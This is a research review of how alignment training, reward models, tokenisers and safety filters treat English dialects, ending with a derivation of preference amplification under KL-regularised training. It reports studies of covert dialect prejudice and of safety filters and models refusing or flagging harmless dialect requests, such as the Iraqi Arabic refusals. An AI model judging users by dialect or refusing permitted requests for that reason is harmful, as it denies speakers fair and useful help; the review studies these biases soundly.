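Aligned models rarely write in a minority dialect unless asked, and native speakers often find the results exaggerated. Most studies of dialect tested only finished chat models, so it is harder to tell how much of this comes from alignment training.

Understanding a dialect, answering in it without being asked and writing it well on request are separate abilities. Painter and colleagues call the difference between understanding and writing the "robustness-generation gap". Comprehension scores therefore don't show whether a model will write in a dialect, and a model that replies in Standard American English may still have understood the dialect.

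### Understanding improves, but unequally

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, ran the first direct test of how alignment training affects different dialects of English. The test measured how well nine small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, including base, SFT and preference-trained versions, understood transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers from the US, India and Nigeria. In the game, one player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The models received each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to supply the word.

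The base models did badly in all three dialects. Llama 2 got about 5% correct and Mistral about 8%. SFT helped the Mistral models a great deal, but most in American English. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the Mistral base model.

| Model after SFT | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

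The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before alignment training to as much as 17.1 points after it. Preference training had much less effect. It improved one model, Zephyr, slightly further on American English and made no significant difference to another, Starling.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that alignment training helps speakers of all three dialects but increases the disparity between them, and they point to developers' choices of examples, prompts and raters. Their results for other languages give this some support. About 13% of the SFT data for Tülu 2, a model meant to be English-only, was in other languages, and the model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages they tested. Even a small share of relevant examples may therefore help, and a dialect missing from the SFT data would not get that help.

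But SFT may have exposed an existing gap rather than created one. A base model that gets 8% right is mostly failing to play the game, so its scores would be low and nearly equal even if it understood American English much better. After SFT taught the model to answer the question, any difference in understanding could appear in its scores. Giving the base models several worked examples first would help to separate these explanations. Some of the gap may also come from local references in the Indian and Nigerian games, which a model could miss even if it knew the grammar well. Ryan and colleagues used released checkpoints and did no training themselves, so they do not claim to have isolated a cause.

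Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models. Kou and colleagues later followed ten model families through their training stages, but they measured the dialect in the models' replies, not comprehension.

More recent tests suggest that finished models still have difficulty recognising dialects. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to identify nine national varieties of English from conversations and to choose a suitable reply. The best model averaged only about 70% across the two tasks. Models tended to mistake Canadian and Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. Misreading a dialect can lead a shopping assistant to offer trousers to a British customer who orders "red pants", meaning underwear. However, the conversations were synthetic, and a short message from a Canadian may contain nothing distinctively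 Canadian.

### Judging the person from the dialect

A model can understand AAE well and still associate it with bad character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted matched guise, a sociolinguistic technique in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave models prompts that never mentioned race, each containing a tweet in AAE or SAE followed by words such as "tends to be", and measured how likely various adjectives were to come next. One AAE tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE version used "I am" instead of "I be".

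The adjectives that GPT-3.5 associated most strongly with AAE were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". When the prompt named African Americans instead, the top adjectives were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". The covert prejudice also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in AAE and 62.1% if it was in SAE.

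Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, with GPT-3, which was not. They rated how favourable each model's top adjectives were, from −2 to 2. For African Americans named as a group, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For AAE text, the rise from −1.15 to −1.03 was not significant. They conclude that feedback training teaches models to mask racism on the surface. One explanation, close to their own, is that raters can recognise and penalise an insult to a named group, but nobody was checking how a dialect affects the model's judgements.

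Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 gives weaker evidence than comparing one model before and after feedback training, because the two models may differ in other ways. The comparison best supports the claim that feedback training failed to remove the covert prejudice. The paper also says in places that such training makes the prejudice stronger, but the evidence for this is weaker because the measured increase could easily be chance.

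Later models show the same prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, asking each for ratings from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. All three models rated the SAE versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and generally gave SAE higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Most differences were small to moderate when the model saw one tweet at a time. They usually grew when it saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants, although this was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

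Kondapally and colleagues also dispute that alignment training has fixed overt bias, since telling a model which tweet was in AAE often made the gap larger. But they labelled the dialect of a particular tweet, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, so both results can be right. Both studies also rely on SAE versions written by crowd workers, who may have tidied up the tweets as well as translating them. Hofmann and colleagues' tests of individual features, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be", reduce this worry, because each feature triggered stereotypes on its own. All three newer models had already gone through alignment training, so testing them shows that the prejudice persists but not how training affected it.

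If a model associates AAE with rudeness, training it to be polite might also make it less likely to write in AAE. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

### What survives in an ordinary reply

Fleisig and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how models reply when they aren't asked to use a dialect. Their retention figures for GPT-3.5 come from about 50 informal texts per variety, taken from letters, text messages and social media. They chose ten distinctive features of vocabulary or grammar for each variety, and two reviewers counted these features in the texts and the replies.

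| Variety of English | Retention | Features in replies | Features in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 230 | 295 |
| Standard British | 72% | 210 | 291 |
| Indian | 16% | 12 | 73 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 5.5 | 44 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 9 | 90 |
| Irish | 4% | 1 | 26 |
| African American | 3% | 2 | 63 |
| Scottish | 3% | 1 | 37 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1 | 40 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1 | 51 |

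Replies kept dialect words more often than dialect grammar, though often only by repeating words from the message. When a Kenyan writer mentioned *nyama choma* (grilled meat), the reply repeated the phrase with its spelling corrected. Nineteen Kenyan messages left out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay", but only one reply did so. GPT-3.5 never used a feature of the eight less prestigious varieties unless the message had used it.

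Spelling also became more American. The share of texts with recognisably British spelling fell from 45% in the British messages to about 5% in the replies, from 59% to 9% for Indian English, and from 67% to 4% for Scottish English. The high retention for Standard British English is therefore a little misleading, because eight of the nine British features that survived were grammatical ones that American English shares.

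The percentages are also not fully comparable between varieties. One of the SAE features was the "-s" in "that helps", which almost any reply will contain, whereas many dialect features only fit particular contexts. A person from Nairobi also might not answer a letter with the same features its writer used, so replies by native speakers would be needed to show how much retention is normal. Still, a lack of occasions does not easily explain why the replies had one feature for 51 in the messages.

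Retention was higher for varieties from larger populations, which Fleisig and colleagues interpret as a sign that the amount of training data matters. With eight varieties and such small counts, this evidence is only suggestive. They did not test a base model, so the study cannot show whether alignment training suppressed these features or the model was never likely to use them. Kou and colleagues followed the same models through training, so their experiment is more informative on this point.

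Native speakers also rated the replies on five-point scales. On average, they rated GPT-3.5's replies to the eight less prestigious varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than its replies to the two standard ones, and its comprehension of the message 9% worse. Replies to Jamaican and Singaporean English seemed particularly condescending. Unexpectedly, replies to AAE were no more stereotyping than replies to the standard varieties. Fleisig and colleagues wonder whether OpenAI had made a special effort with AAE, but they have no evidence that it did. Speakers also found the replies to non-American varieties about 10% more respectful, possibly because they associate standard English with respect.

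### Writing a dialect on request

When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style and tone of each message, its replies became 14% less formal, but speakers rated them 9% more stereotyping and 6% worse at understanding the message. Given the same instruction, GPT-4 was warmer than GPT-3.5 and 10% better at comprehension, but 18% more stereotyping.

The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was larger for the standard varieties (39%) than for the others (14%), so GPT-4 may have exaggerated everyone's style, including that of Americans. That would be a general weakness in imitation, although a caricature probably does more harm to people who already face prejudice for how they speak.

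Reactions varied widely between speakers. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me", while an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect. Most participants lived in Europe or North America, so people in Lagos or Kingston might have judged the replies differently.

Later models still have trouble with grammar. When Oh and colleagues used leading models to turn American conversations into other varieties of English, the models handled vocabulary and spelling well when given explicit rules. But they kept using grammar that Standard American English accepts, even when told not to, so the researchers had to apply the grammatical rules one at a time. Without good rules, the models also made mistakes in vocabulary and spelling. They changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant", and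 used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American ones.

These failures come from gaps in knowledge as well as from habit. Loosening a model's default style would not correct its mistaken use of "aubergine" as the Australian word. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues also thought that a model should avoid many of a dialect's grammatical features and leave them to its speakers, so using more features does not always improve a reply.

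### American and British English

Comparing American with British English is a useful way to study bias against dialects because both are prestigious standards. British English has dictionaries, newspapers and a vast body of edited writing. No sensible rater would mark "colour" as an error, nor would a safety filter flag it as abuse. If models still favour American forms, stigma cannot be the main reason, and an imbalance in the training data is a likely one. The two varieties are also so similar that researchers can swap one word for another and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

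Nayeem and Rafiei used their 1,813 matched pairs to look for a skew towards American English at each step of building a model. All six pretraining corpora they examined favoured American forms, which made up 73% to 87% of spelling matches and 61% to 75% of vocabulary matches. All 21 public alignment-training datasets they checked did too. American forms made up 76% of the nearly 29 million matches in these datasets, and 81% in the data for preference training, reward models and safety. So alignment training adds text with a similar skew rather than correcting it.

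American English also has an advantage in tokenisers, the programs that split text into the pieces a model reads and writes. In the vocabulary pairs, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the American words into 2.21 pieces on average and their British equivalents into 2.57. Across nine tokenisers, the British words needed 13% to 19% more pieces. For spelling, the difference was at most about 5%, and one tokeniser slightly favoured the British forms. Some of the difference may only reflect word length, since "colour" is longer than "color". StableLM-2, a model from a British developer, splits all the paired words exactly as GPT-4's tokeniser does, which suggests that a company can inherit an American skew by reusing another company's tools.

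Nayeem and Rafiei ran the most relevant test of alignment training. They measured the probability that models assigned to paired sentences differing only in regional form, and kept only pairs with the same number of tokens so that the tokeniser could not explain the result. All ten models, base and post-trained versions from five families, assigned lower probability to the British sentences. The gap was wider after alignment training in every family.

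Nayeem and Rafiei's study is the closest later check on Ryan and colleagues' finding that alignment training widens differences between dialects, though it measures probability rather than understanding. It does not prove that alignment training taught the models to prefer American English, because training can make a model more certain in general, which alone could widen an existing gap. Nayeem and Rafiei say that establishing a cause would take a controlled experiment.

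Ten chat models were asked to answer questions in "English" in about 50 words, and the DiAlign method classed 66% to 79% of the answers as American. By the same method, the American share of the pretraining corpora was 72% to 80%. The models' default output is therefore about as American as the text they learned from, with no sign of the near-total disappearance that Fleisig and colleagues found for Jamaican English or African American English.

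Asking for British English reduced American usage more in large models than in small ones. On encyclopedia-style questions, the American share fell from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o and from 76% to 42% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 74% to 70% for StableLM-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters. DiAlign scores regional words, and a short answer may contain few of them. Without British writers' answers to the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of GPT-4o's 45% reflects a failure to follow the request. But if a model cannot reliably write British English, which has centuries of published books, it is unlikely to do better with a variety that people mostly speak.

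### When a model polishes someone's writing

People also use chat models to edit their own writing, so a model's default style can replace theirs. The main studies of this measure personal style and tone, not dialect, but a model that treats SAE grammar as correct will probably remove dialect grammar when a user asks it to fix mistakes. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, cited in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026), a model's writing suggestions shifted Indian writers towards Western style.

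In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the texts became more alike in complexity. They report that the variance fell by 21% to 50%, which holds for nine of the twelve comparisons they highlight. In one of the exceptions, variance rose when Llama 3 corrected only the syntax and grammar of abstracts, so lighter editing does not always make writing more uniform.

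Polishing also made authors' traits harder to predict from their writing. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age, gender and political affiliation from people's original texts, then applied them to the polished versions. Accuracy, measured by F1 score on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For age group it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing. The errors leaned towards classifying polished texts as the work of older people, men and Democrats. Some authors might welcome being harder to profile.

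However, the classifiers had not been trained on polished text, so the clues might have changed form without disappearing. Chen and Chen tested this for signals of mood and attitude by retraining their classifiers on polished messages. Retraining recovered only 39% of the lost information about hostility and 54% of that about politeness. The rest was either lost or undetectable by that kind of classifier. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

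To reword the messages without trying to improve them, Chen and Chen also translated them into German and back. This changed 21% of the word pieces but kept 89% to 100% of each social signal, so rewording alone does not explain the loss. Llama changed 36% and kept 42% of the toxicity signal, while Qwen3-14B changed only 10% and kept nearly everything. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on the model and on how heavily it edits. A user who asks a model to polish a message may want an insult softened, but softening is a problem when the reader needs to know how angry or distressed the writer is.

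Neither study compares a base model with its aligned version, which would be awkward because base models do not reliably follow editing instructions. The results show how chat models change people's writing, but they cannot show that alignment training caused the models to edit this way.

Newer models have the same tendency. In *Voice Under Revision*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal narratives, and they changed the texts in a similar direction whether the prompt asked them to improve the text or only to rewrite it. Authors also have trouble restoring their own style afterwards. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written drafts to match their personal style. The edited texts were more varied than the drafts, but they were still closer to the model's writing than to the participants' unaided writing.

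## Do the models that score answers mark down minority dialects?

If reward models score an answer in AAE lower than the same answer in SAE, they push chat models towards SAE, which may be one reason chat models rarely write in AAE. Two studies have tested for this penalty. One found a clear penalty on answers that software had converted into AAE, but no consistent penalty on text by human writers. The other found small gaps that favoured SAE on some tasks and AAE on others. Safety classifiers, which score text for abuse or danger, have a longer history of flagging harmless AAE.

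### The same answers in two dialects

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. For some items, human raters had picked the better answer. For others, the benchmark's developers paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's and assumed the strong model's was better. The researchers removed items that contained code and used software to convert the remaining 1,843 into AAE. Ten rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten more changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

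In one experiment, the prompt and both answers were in the same dialect, and all 17 models picked the better answer less often when that dialect was AAE. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, or about 74 extra mistakes in 1,843 items. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models and ranged from 1 to 7 points.

Some of the mistakes involved safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN as "1234". When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were in AAE, it scored the answer with the PIN higher. Another model made the opposite mistake on a question about where to have a sick dog put down. In SAE it favoured a sympathetic answer that suggested talking to a vet, but in AAE it favoured a flat refusal.

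The drop in accuracy suggests that reward models are worse at judging the quality of answers in AAE, assuming the translation did not change which answer was better. It does not show that they mark AAE down, because both answers were in AAE and an equal penalty on each would not have changed which one scored higher. Part of the drop may also come from unfamiliar text in general, and a comparison with equally altered SAE would show whether it does.

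A more direct test compared the scores of the SAE and AAE versions of the same answer. All 17 models gave the SAE version a higher score on average. The effect size d, the average difference in standard deviations, ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

The experiment closest to a real conversation paired AAE prompts with replies in either AAE or SAE. Every model scored the SAE replies higher on average, with d between 0.34 and 0.85. For SAE prompts, the advantage was between 0.39 and 0.96. Averaged over all models, the SAE advantage was 0.57 for AAE prompts and 0.62 for SAE prompts, so the user's dialect made little difference. Training a chat model on these scores would reward it for answering everyone in SAE.

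### Human-written text

The consistent penalty disappeared when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Of these, 2,019 were pairs of tweets that Kondapally and colleagues also used, for which crowd workers wrote the SAE versions. The other 346 came from online sources and transcribed speech. The table compares the two datasets. A positive d means the SAE version scored higher.

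| Texts | Range of d | Models favouring SAE | Models favouring AAE | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark answers translated by rules | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

On the human-written pairs, the average d was about −0.07, very slightly in favour of AAE. Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to rate how closely each text resembled AAE. As the resemblance grew, the reward fell in nine models and rose in eight. They say this partly bridges the gap between the two datasets, but it is close to an even split. The texts in this comparison also differ in content, so content rather than dialect may explain a lower reward.

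The disagreement may arise because dialect text produced by rules sounds unnatural. In earlier tests, AAE-speaking linguistics students gave the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Few people would also write a long, formal, bulleted answer with dialect spellings throughout. The SAE originals were not rewritten, so they don't have this disadvantage.

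The human-written test has a different weakness. Reward models learn to score answers to requests, but the tweets weren't answers to anything, so the researchers left the prompt empty. Nobody knows how this affects the scores. The crowd workers may also have made the tweets duller when rewriting them in SAE, which could lower the scores of those versions.

The results also depend on the type of reward model. Five of the 17 are chat models trained with DPO, and their "score" for a text reflects how much more probable DPO made it. The three strongest preferences for AAE all came from this group. But excluding these five doesn't remove the disagreement between the datasets, because on the human-written pairs, five of the other 12 models favoured SAE, five favoured AAE and two showed no clear difference.

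If AAE features in themselves lowered the reward, the human-written pairs should show a larger penalty than the benchmark pairs, because their two versions differ more in dialect. The classifier gave the original AAE texts an average AAE probability of 0.39 and their SAE versions 0.19. For the benchmark's preferred answers, translation into AAE raised the average only from 0.06 to 0.10. However, the classifier was trained on tweets, so it may underestimate AAE in formal prose.

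Neither dataset shows how a reward model would score a good reply by an AAE speaker. The benchmark has realistic requests and replies, but its AAE is artificial. The human-written pairs contain real AAE but don't include requests. Mire and colleagues therefore recommend collecting both requests and replies from AAE speakers.

### Changing the question instead of the answer

In *The Dialect Tax* (August 2026), the Oxford researcher Elle kept the answer the same and changed the dialect of the question. The questions came from ReDial, a set of 1,200 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning, each written in both SAE and AAE. Ten reward models, none of which Mire and colleagues had used, scored the correct answer to each version. A reward model that responded only to meaning would give the answer the same score in both cases.

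Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant gap, but five gave higher scores to answers to SAE questions and three to answers to AAE questions. The direction also changed with the task. Across all models, answers to programming questions scored higher when the question was in SAE, while answers to logic and planning questions scored higher when it was in AAE. Mathematics showed no significant gap. All four effects were small, with d at most 0.25 in either direction. The models also score on very different scales, so those with the widest range influence these averages most.

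Two of the reward models came from the same developer and differed mainly in their starting point. The one built on the base version of Llama 8B favoured SAE questions, and the one built on the chat version favoured AAE questions. This might mean alignment training reversed the gap, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

A score gap between questions should also affect training less than a gap between answers, because training mostly compares several answers to the same request. If every answer to an AAE question scores 0.2 lower, the ranking of those answers doesn't change, so the gap doesn't train the chat model to avoid AAE. The gap would matter more in a system that compared scores across users, for example to decide which conversations to use as training data.

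Elle also scored single tokens (words or word pieces) as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" On average, tokens that appeared only in the AAE texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless" (average d = 0.24). This is evidence against the idea that reward models simply penalise a list of AAE words. But we can learn little from this test about how reward models judge whole replies, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect and the tokens in the two groups do not match in meaning.

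### How far the two studies agree

Both studies support the claim that a reward model's score can change with dialect even when the meaning stays nearly the same, but not the broader claim that reward models penalise AAE wherever it appears. Their results are compatible, because a reward model could score answers to AAE questions normally and still penalise answers written in AAE.

The most relevant evidence on the dialect of a chat model's replies is Mire and colleagues' finding that SAE replies scored higher even after AAE prompts. This held for all 17 models, but it depends entirely on AAE text generated by rules. It fits with Kou and colleagues' finding that DPO favoured matching British or Australian spelling over matching AAE. Neither reward-model study trained a chat model on the scores, so neither shows how much a gap of this size would change what the model writes.

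### Differences outside the reward model

*The Dialect Tax* also examines earlier parts of the system, which helps show how much of the problem could come from reward models. Tokenisers split AAE into slightly more pieces than SAE, about 0.07 more per word. To test whether this explains worse performance on AAE, Elle made nine chat models read the questions one character at a time. The accuracy gap between SAE and AAE grew in five models and shrank in four, so word splitting is probably not the main cause.

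Base models also predict AAE less accurately than SAE. In all nine that Elle tested, the prediction loss was higher for the AAE version of a question, by about 0.56 nats (units of surprise based on natural logarithms) per token on average. This means that the probability the model gave each token, or piece of text, was typically about 1.75 times as high in the SAE version as in the AAE version. Because the gap already exists in base models, alignment training cannot be its only source.

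Elle then examined what the models would learn from each version. The gradient of a text is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. One might expect two texts with the same content to change the parameters in similar directions. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the gradient of an SAE question and that of another text.

| Text compared with the SAE question | Similarity of gradients |
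|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE question | 0.57 |
| The same question with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same question with random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 |
| The same question with 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same question in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same question in randomly mixed capitals | 0.34 |

Translating a question into AAE changed the gradient more than replacing it with a different SAE question, and about as much as dropping 15% of its characters. Elle concludes that AAE content is harder for models to learn from, but gradients that point in different directions show only that the model would learn something different, not that it would learn less. Some questions also share stock instructions, which may make unrelated SAE questions look unusually alike.

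The AAE version lowered accuracy by 3.09 points on average, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for typos and for translation into other languages, so unfamiliar spelling alone is unlikely to explain the loss. Newer and larger models also did worse on the AAE version. When it could reason step by step, GPT-5.5 answered 91.1% of the SAE questions correctly and 88.0% of the AAE ones.

Elle did not train any models, so the study shows where differences are visible but not which part of training created them.

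### Toxicity classifiers

Before chat models became popular, researchers had already found that safety tools misjudge AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises the best-known study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). In widely used hate speech datasets, features of AAE were correlated with toxicity labels, and classifiers trained on them learned the correlation. These classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in AAE or by people who identified as African American.

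The bias came from people as well as software. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. In a 2022 study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The people who rate chatbot answers could have similar biases, and a reward model would learn them in the same way.

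Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five labeled tweets in African American English as abusive substantially more often than tweets in Standard American English.

Classifiers can also label friendly language as abuse. HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, includes harmless sentences in which people use a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way. Its developers tested four systems, which labelled only about 18% to 40% of these sentences as harmless but made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing such as "That's a great fucking idea." Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few friendly uses of slurs.

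These errors can affect what a language model writes if developers use such classifiers to make it less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues made an early version of the argument that safety training narrows language. They warned that detoxification can make a model worse at handling the language of minority groups. If a classifier treats features of AAE as signs of toxicity, training a model to avoid toxic text also teaches it to avoid AAE.

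### False alarms in newer filters

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, warns developers that safety classifiers often raise false alarms about content related to marginalised groups.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that check a prompt before an image generator draws anything. The study used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 2,400 harmless image descriptions in five dialects, then ran them through the filters. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the descriptions in SAE, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, a variety that many Mexican Americans speak. The rate for Indian English was about the same as for SAE, and the rate for Jamaican English was lower, at 8.0%.

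One example prompt described a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. NSFW-T scored the SAE version 0.07, below its threshold of 0.5. The AAE version, which included "soft light comin' through da window", scored 0.69, so the filter blocked it.

Another filter, LatentGuard, flagged far fewer harmless descriptions overall: 3.8% in SAE, 8.1% in AAE and 2.8% in Chicano English. Both filters made more mistakes on AAE, but their results differed for Chicano English. A developer who tested only one filter or one dialect could easily miss the problem.

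Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the SAE prompts until they had changed as much as the dialect versions, as measured by an embedding model. They conclude that the filters react to dialect features and not just to unusual text. They also retrained the NSFW-T classifier on different mixtures of dialects while keeping the amount of data the same. Training on equal shares of SAE and the five dialects removed the penalty, which is good evidence that unbalanced training data can cause false alarms. However, the training and test prompts both came from GPT-5.4, so the retrained filter might do worse on text by real speakers. These filters check image prompts, and the ones that protect chatbots may behave differently.

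Sabadin and colleagues tested five open safety systems that screen messages to or from a chatbot, including two current multilingual guard models. The tests covered eleven languages and included harmful and harmless messages with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a typical native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The study compared languages rather than dialects of English, but it shows that a better system can still work poorly for some groups of users.

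### Refusals that differ by dialect

A model or its safety filter can also refuse a harmless request because of the dialect. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, tested 27 models on Iraqi Arabic and on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing and news. Claude Fable 5 refused 12% of the 50 questions that tested understanding of Iraqi Arabic. The refused questions asked about everyday words such as *hassa* ("now") and *khosh* ("good"). The model refused none of the questions in Modern Standard Arabic, and the other 26 models refused no questions in either variety.

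The 12% corresponds to six questions, although the paper also gives the number as seven. Either number is small, but the same questions failed in three separate runs, so the refusals were not random. Anthropic's system returned no text and gave the reason as "cyber", its category for material about cyberattacks. This suggests that a safety filter stopped the request, perhaps before the model began to answer. Two other Claude models without the same extra safeguards answered every question, which also suggests that the refusals came from the safeguards rather than from a failure to understand Iraqi Arabic.

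Evidence from English dialects is less clear. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The instruction was in SAE, AAE or Singlish, but the sentence openings stayed the same. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. For Gemma-3-12B, the researchers counted both outright refusals, which were very rare, and "soft" refusals, in which the model avoided the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. The rates of soft refusal were:

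- 4.3% for SAE
- 5.2% for AAE
- 0.7% for Singlish

The difference between SAE and AAE is small enough to be due to chance. The Singlish rate is clearly lower, but the researchers tested each dialect with only one instruction, reused for every sentence. The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and the Singlish one ended with "can". Slightly different wording in the same dialect might have given a different rate, so the results may reflect these instructions more than the dialects.

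Haq and Saldías emphasise a much larger difference, between users who write in a dialect and users who state their identity. Gemma gave soft refusals 28% of the time when the instruction was in SAE but the user said he was a Black man. The abstract's claim that dialect greatly reduces refusals refers mainly to this comparison, and does not mean that AAE speakers got fewer refusals than people who wrote in SAE without mentioning their race.

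Tone can also affect refusals, as Miao and colleagues found with distressed users. The casual wording of the AAE instruction may therefore matter as much as its dialect.

### Safety training or helpfulness training?

If reward models penalise AAE, they could have learned to do so from safety examples, helpfulness examples or both. Mire and colleagues' benchmark contains both kinds, but the average drop in accuracy combines them.

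*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of safety training. It compares how the standard Llama 3.1 8B and an "uncensored" version without its safeguards answered the same AAE questions. Accuracy differed by about 1%, but the uncensored version's explanations scored 11% higher on a measure of reading ease. The paper treats simpler explanations as part of the models' biased response to AAE, so it concludes that removing the safeguards made the bias worse.

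This result is at most weak evidence against the idea that safety training causes unequal treatment of dialects, because the comparison used only AAE questions and the uncensored version may write more simply for everyone. The comparison also measured how readable the explanations were, not whether they contained AAE.

The refusals in *Mizan* suggest the opposite, since they occurred only in the model with extra safeguards. Both results can be true, because a filter that blocks messages is a different safety measure from training that changes how a model writes. None of these studies trained the same chat model on the same helpfulness data with and without safety examples. Doing that and measuring the dialect of the models' ordinary replies would show whether safety examples reduce the use of AAE.

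## Why would a small preference remove a way of speaking?

Preference training can turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in what a model writes. Suppose 55% of raters pick a reply in standard English over an equally good one in dialect, and the model starts out giving the standard reply four times as often as the dialect one. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the ideal trained model gives the standard reply about 30 times as often. This can happen even if the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, because the training objective itself produces the change.

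### From rewards to probabilities

Take a single prompt, x, and a possible answer, y:

- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this answer before the training stage begins.
- π(y|x) is the probability that it does so afterwards.
- r(x,y) is the reward for the answer.
- β is the strength of the KL penalty.

The training algorithm tries to make the average reward, minus the penalty, as large as possible:

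J = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Both sums run over all possible answers. The second sum, the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies his textbook, finds the best π by merging the two sums. Because r equals β ln exp(r/β), they become

J = −β Σ π(y|x) ln(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))

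The terms π_ref exp(r/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

J now equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. DPO has the same ideal solution.

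When two answers are compared, Z(x) cancels out. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the resulting ratio to study variety:

new odds = starting odds × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

The table applies it to two equally useful replies, one standard and one in dialect, that start at odds of 4 to 1.

| Reward advantage of the standard reply | β | New odds, standard to dialect | Share of dialect |
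|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4.9 to 1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 30 to 1 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 218 to 1 | 0.5% |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.54 to 1 | 65% |

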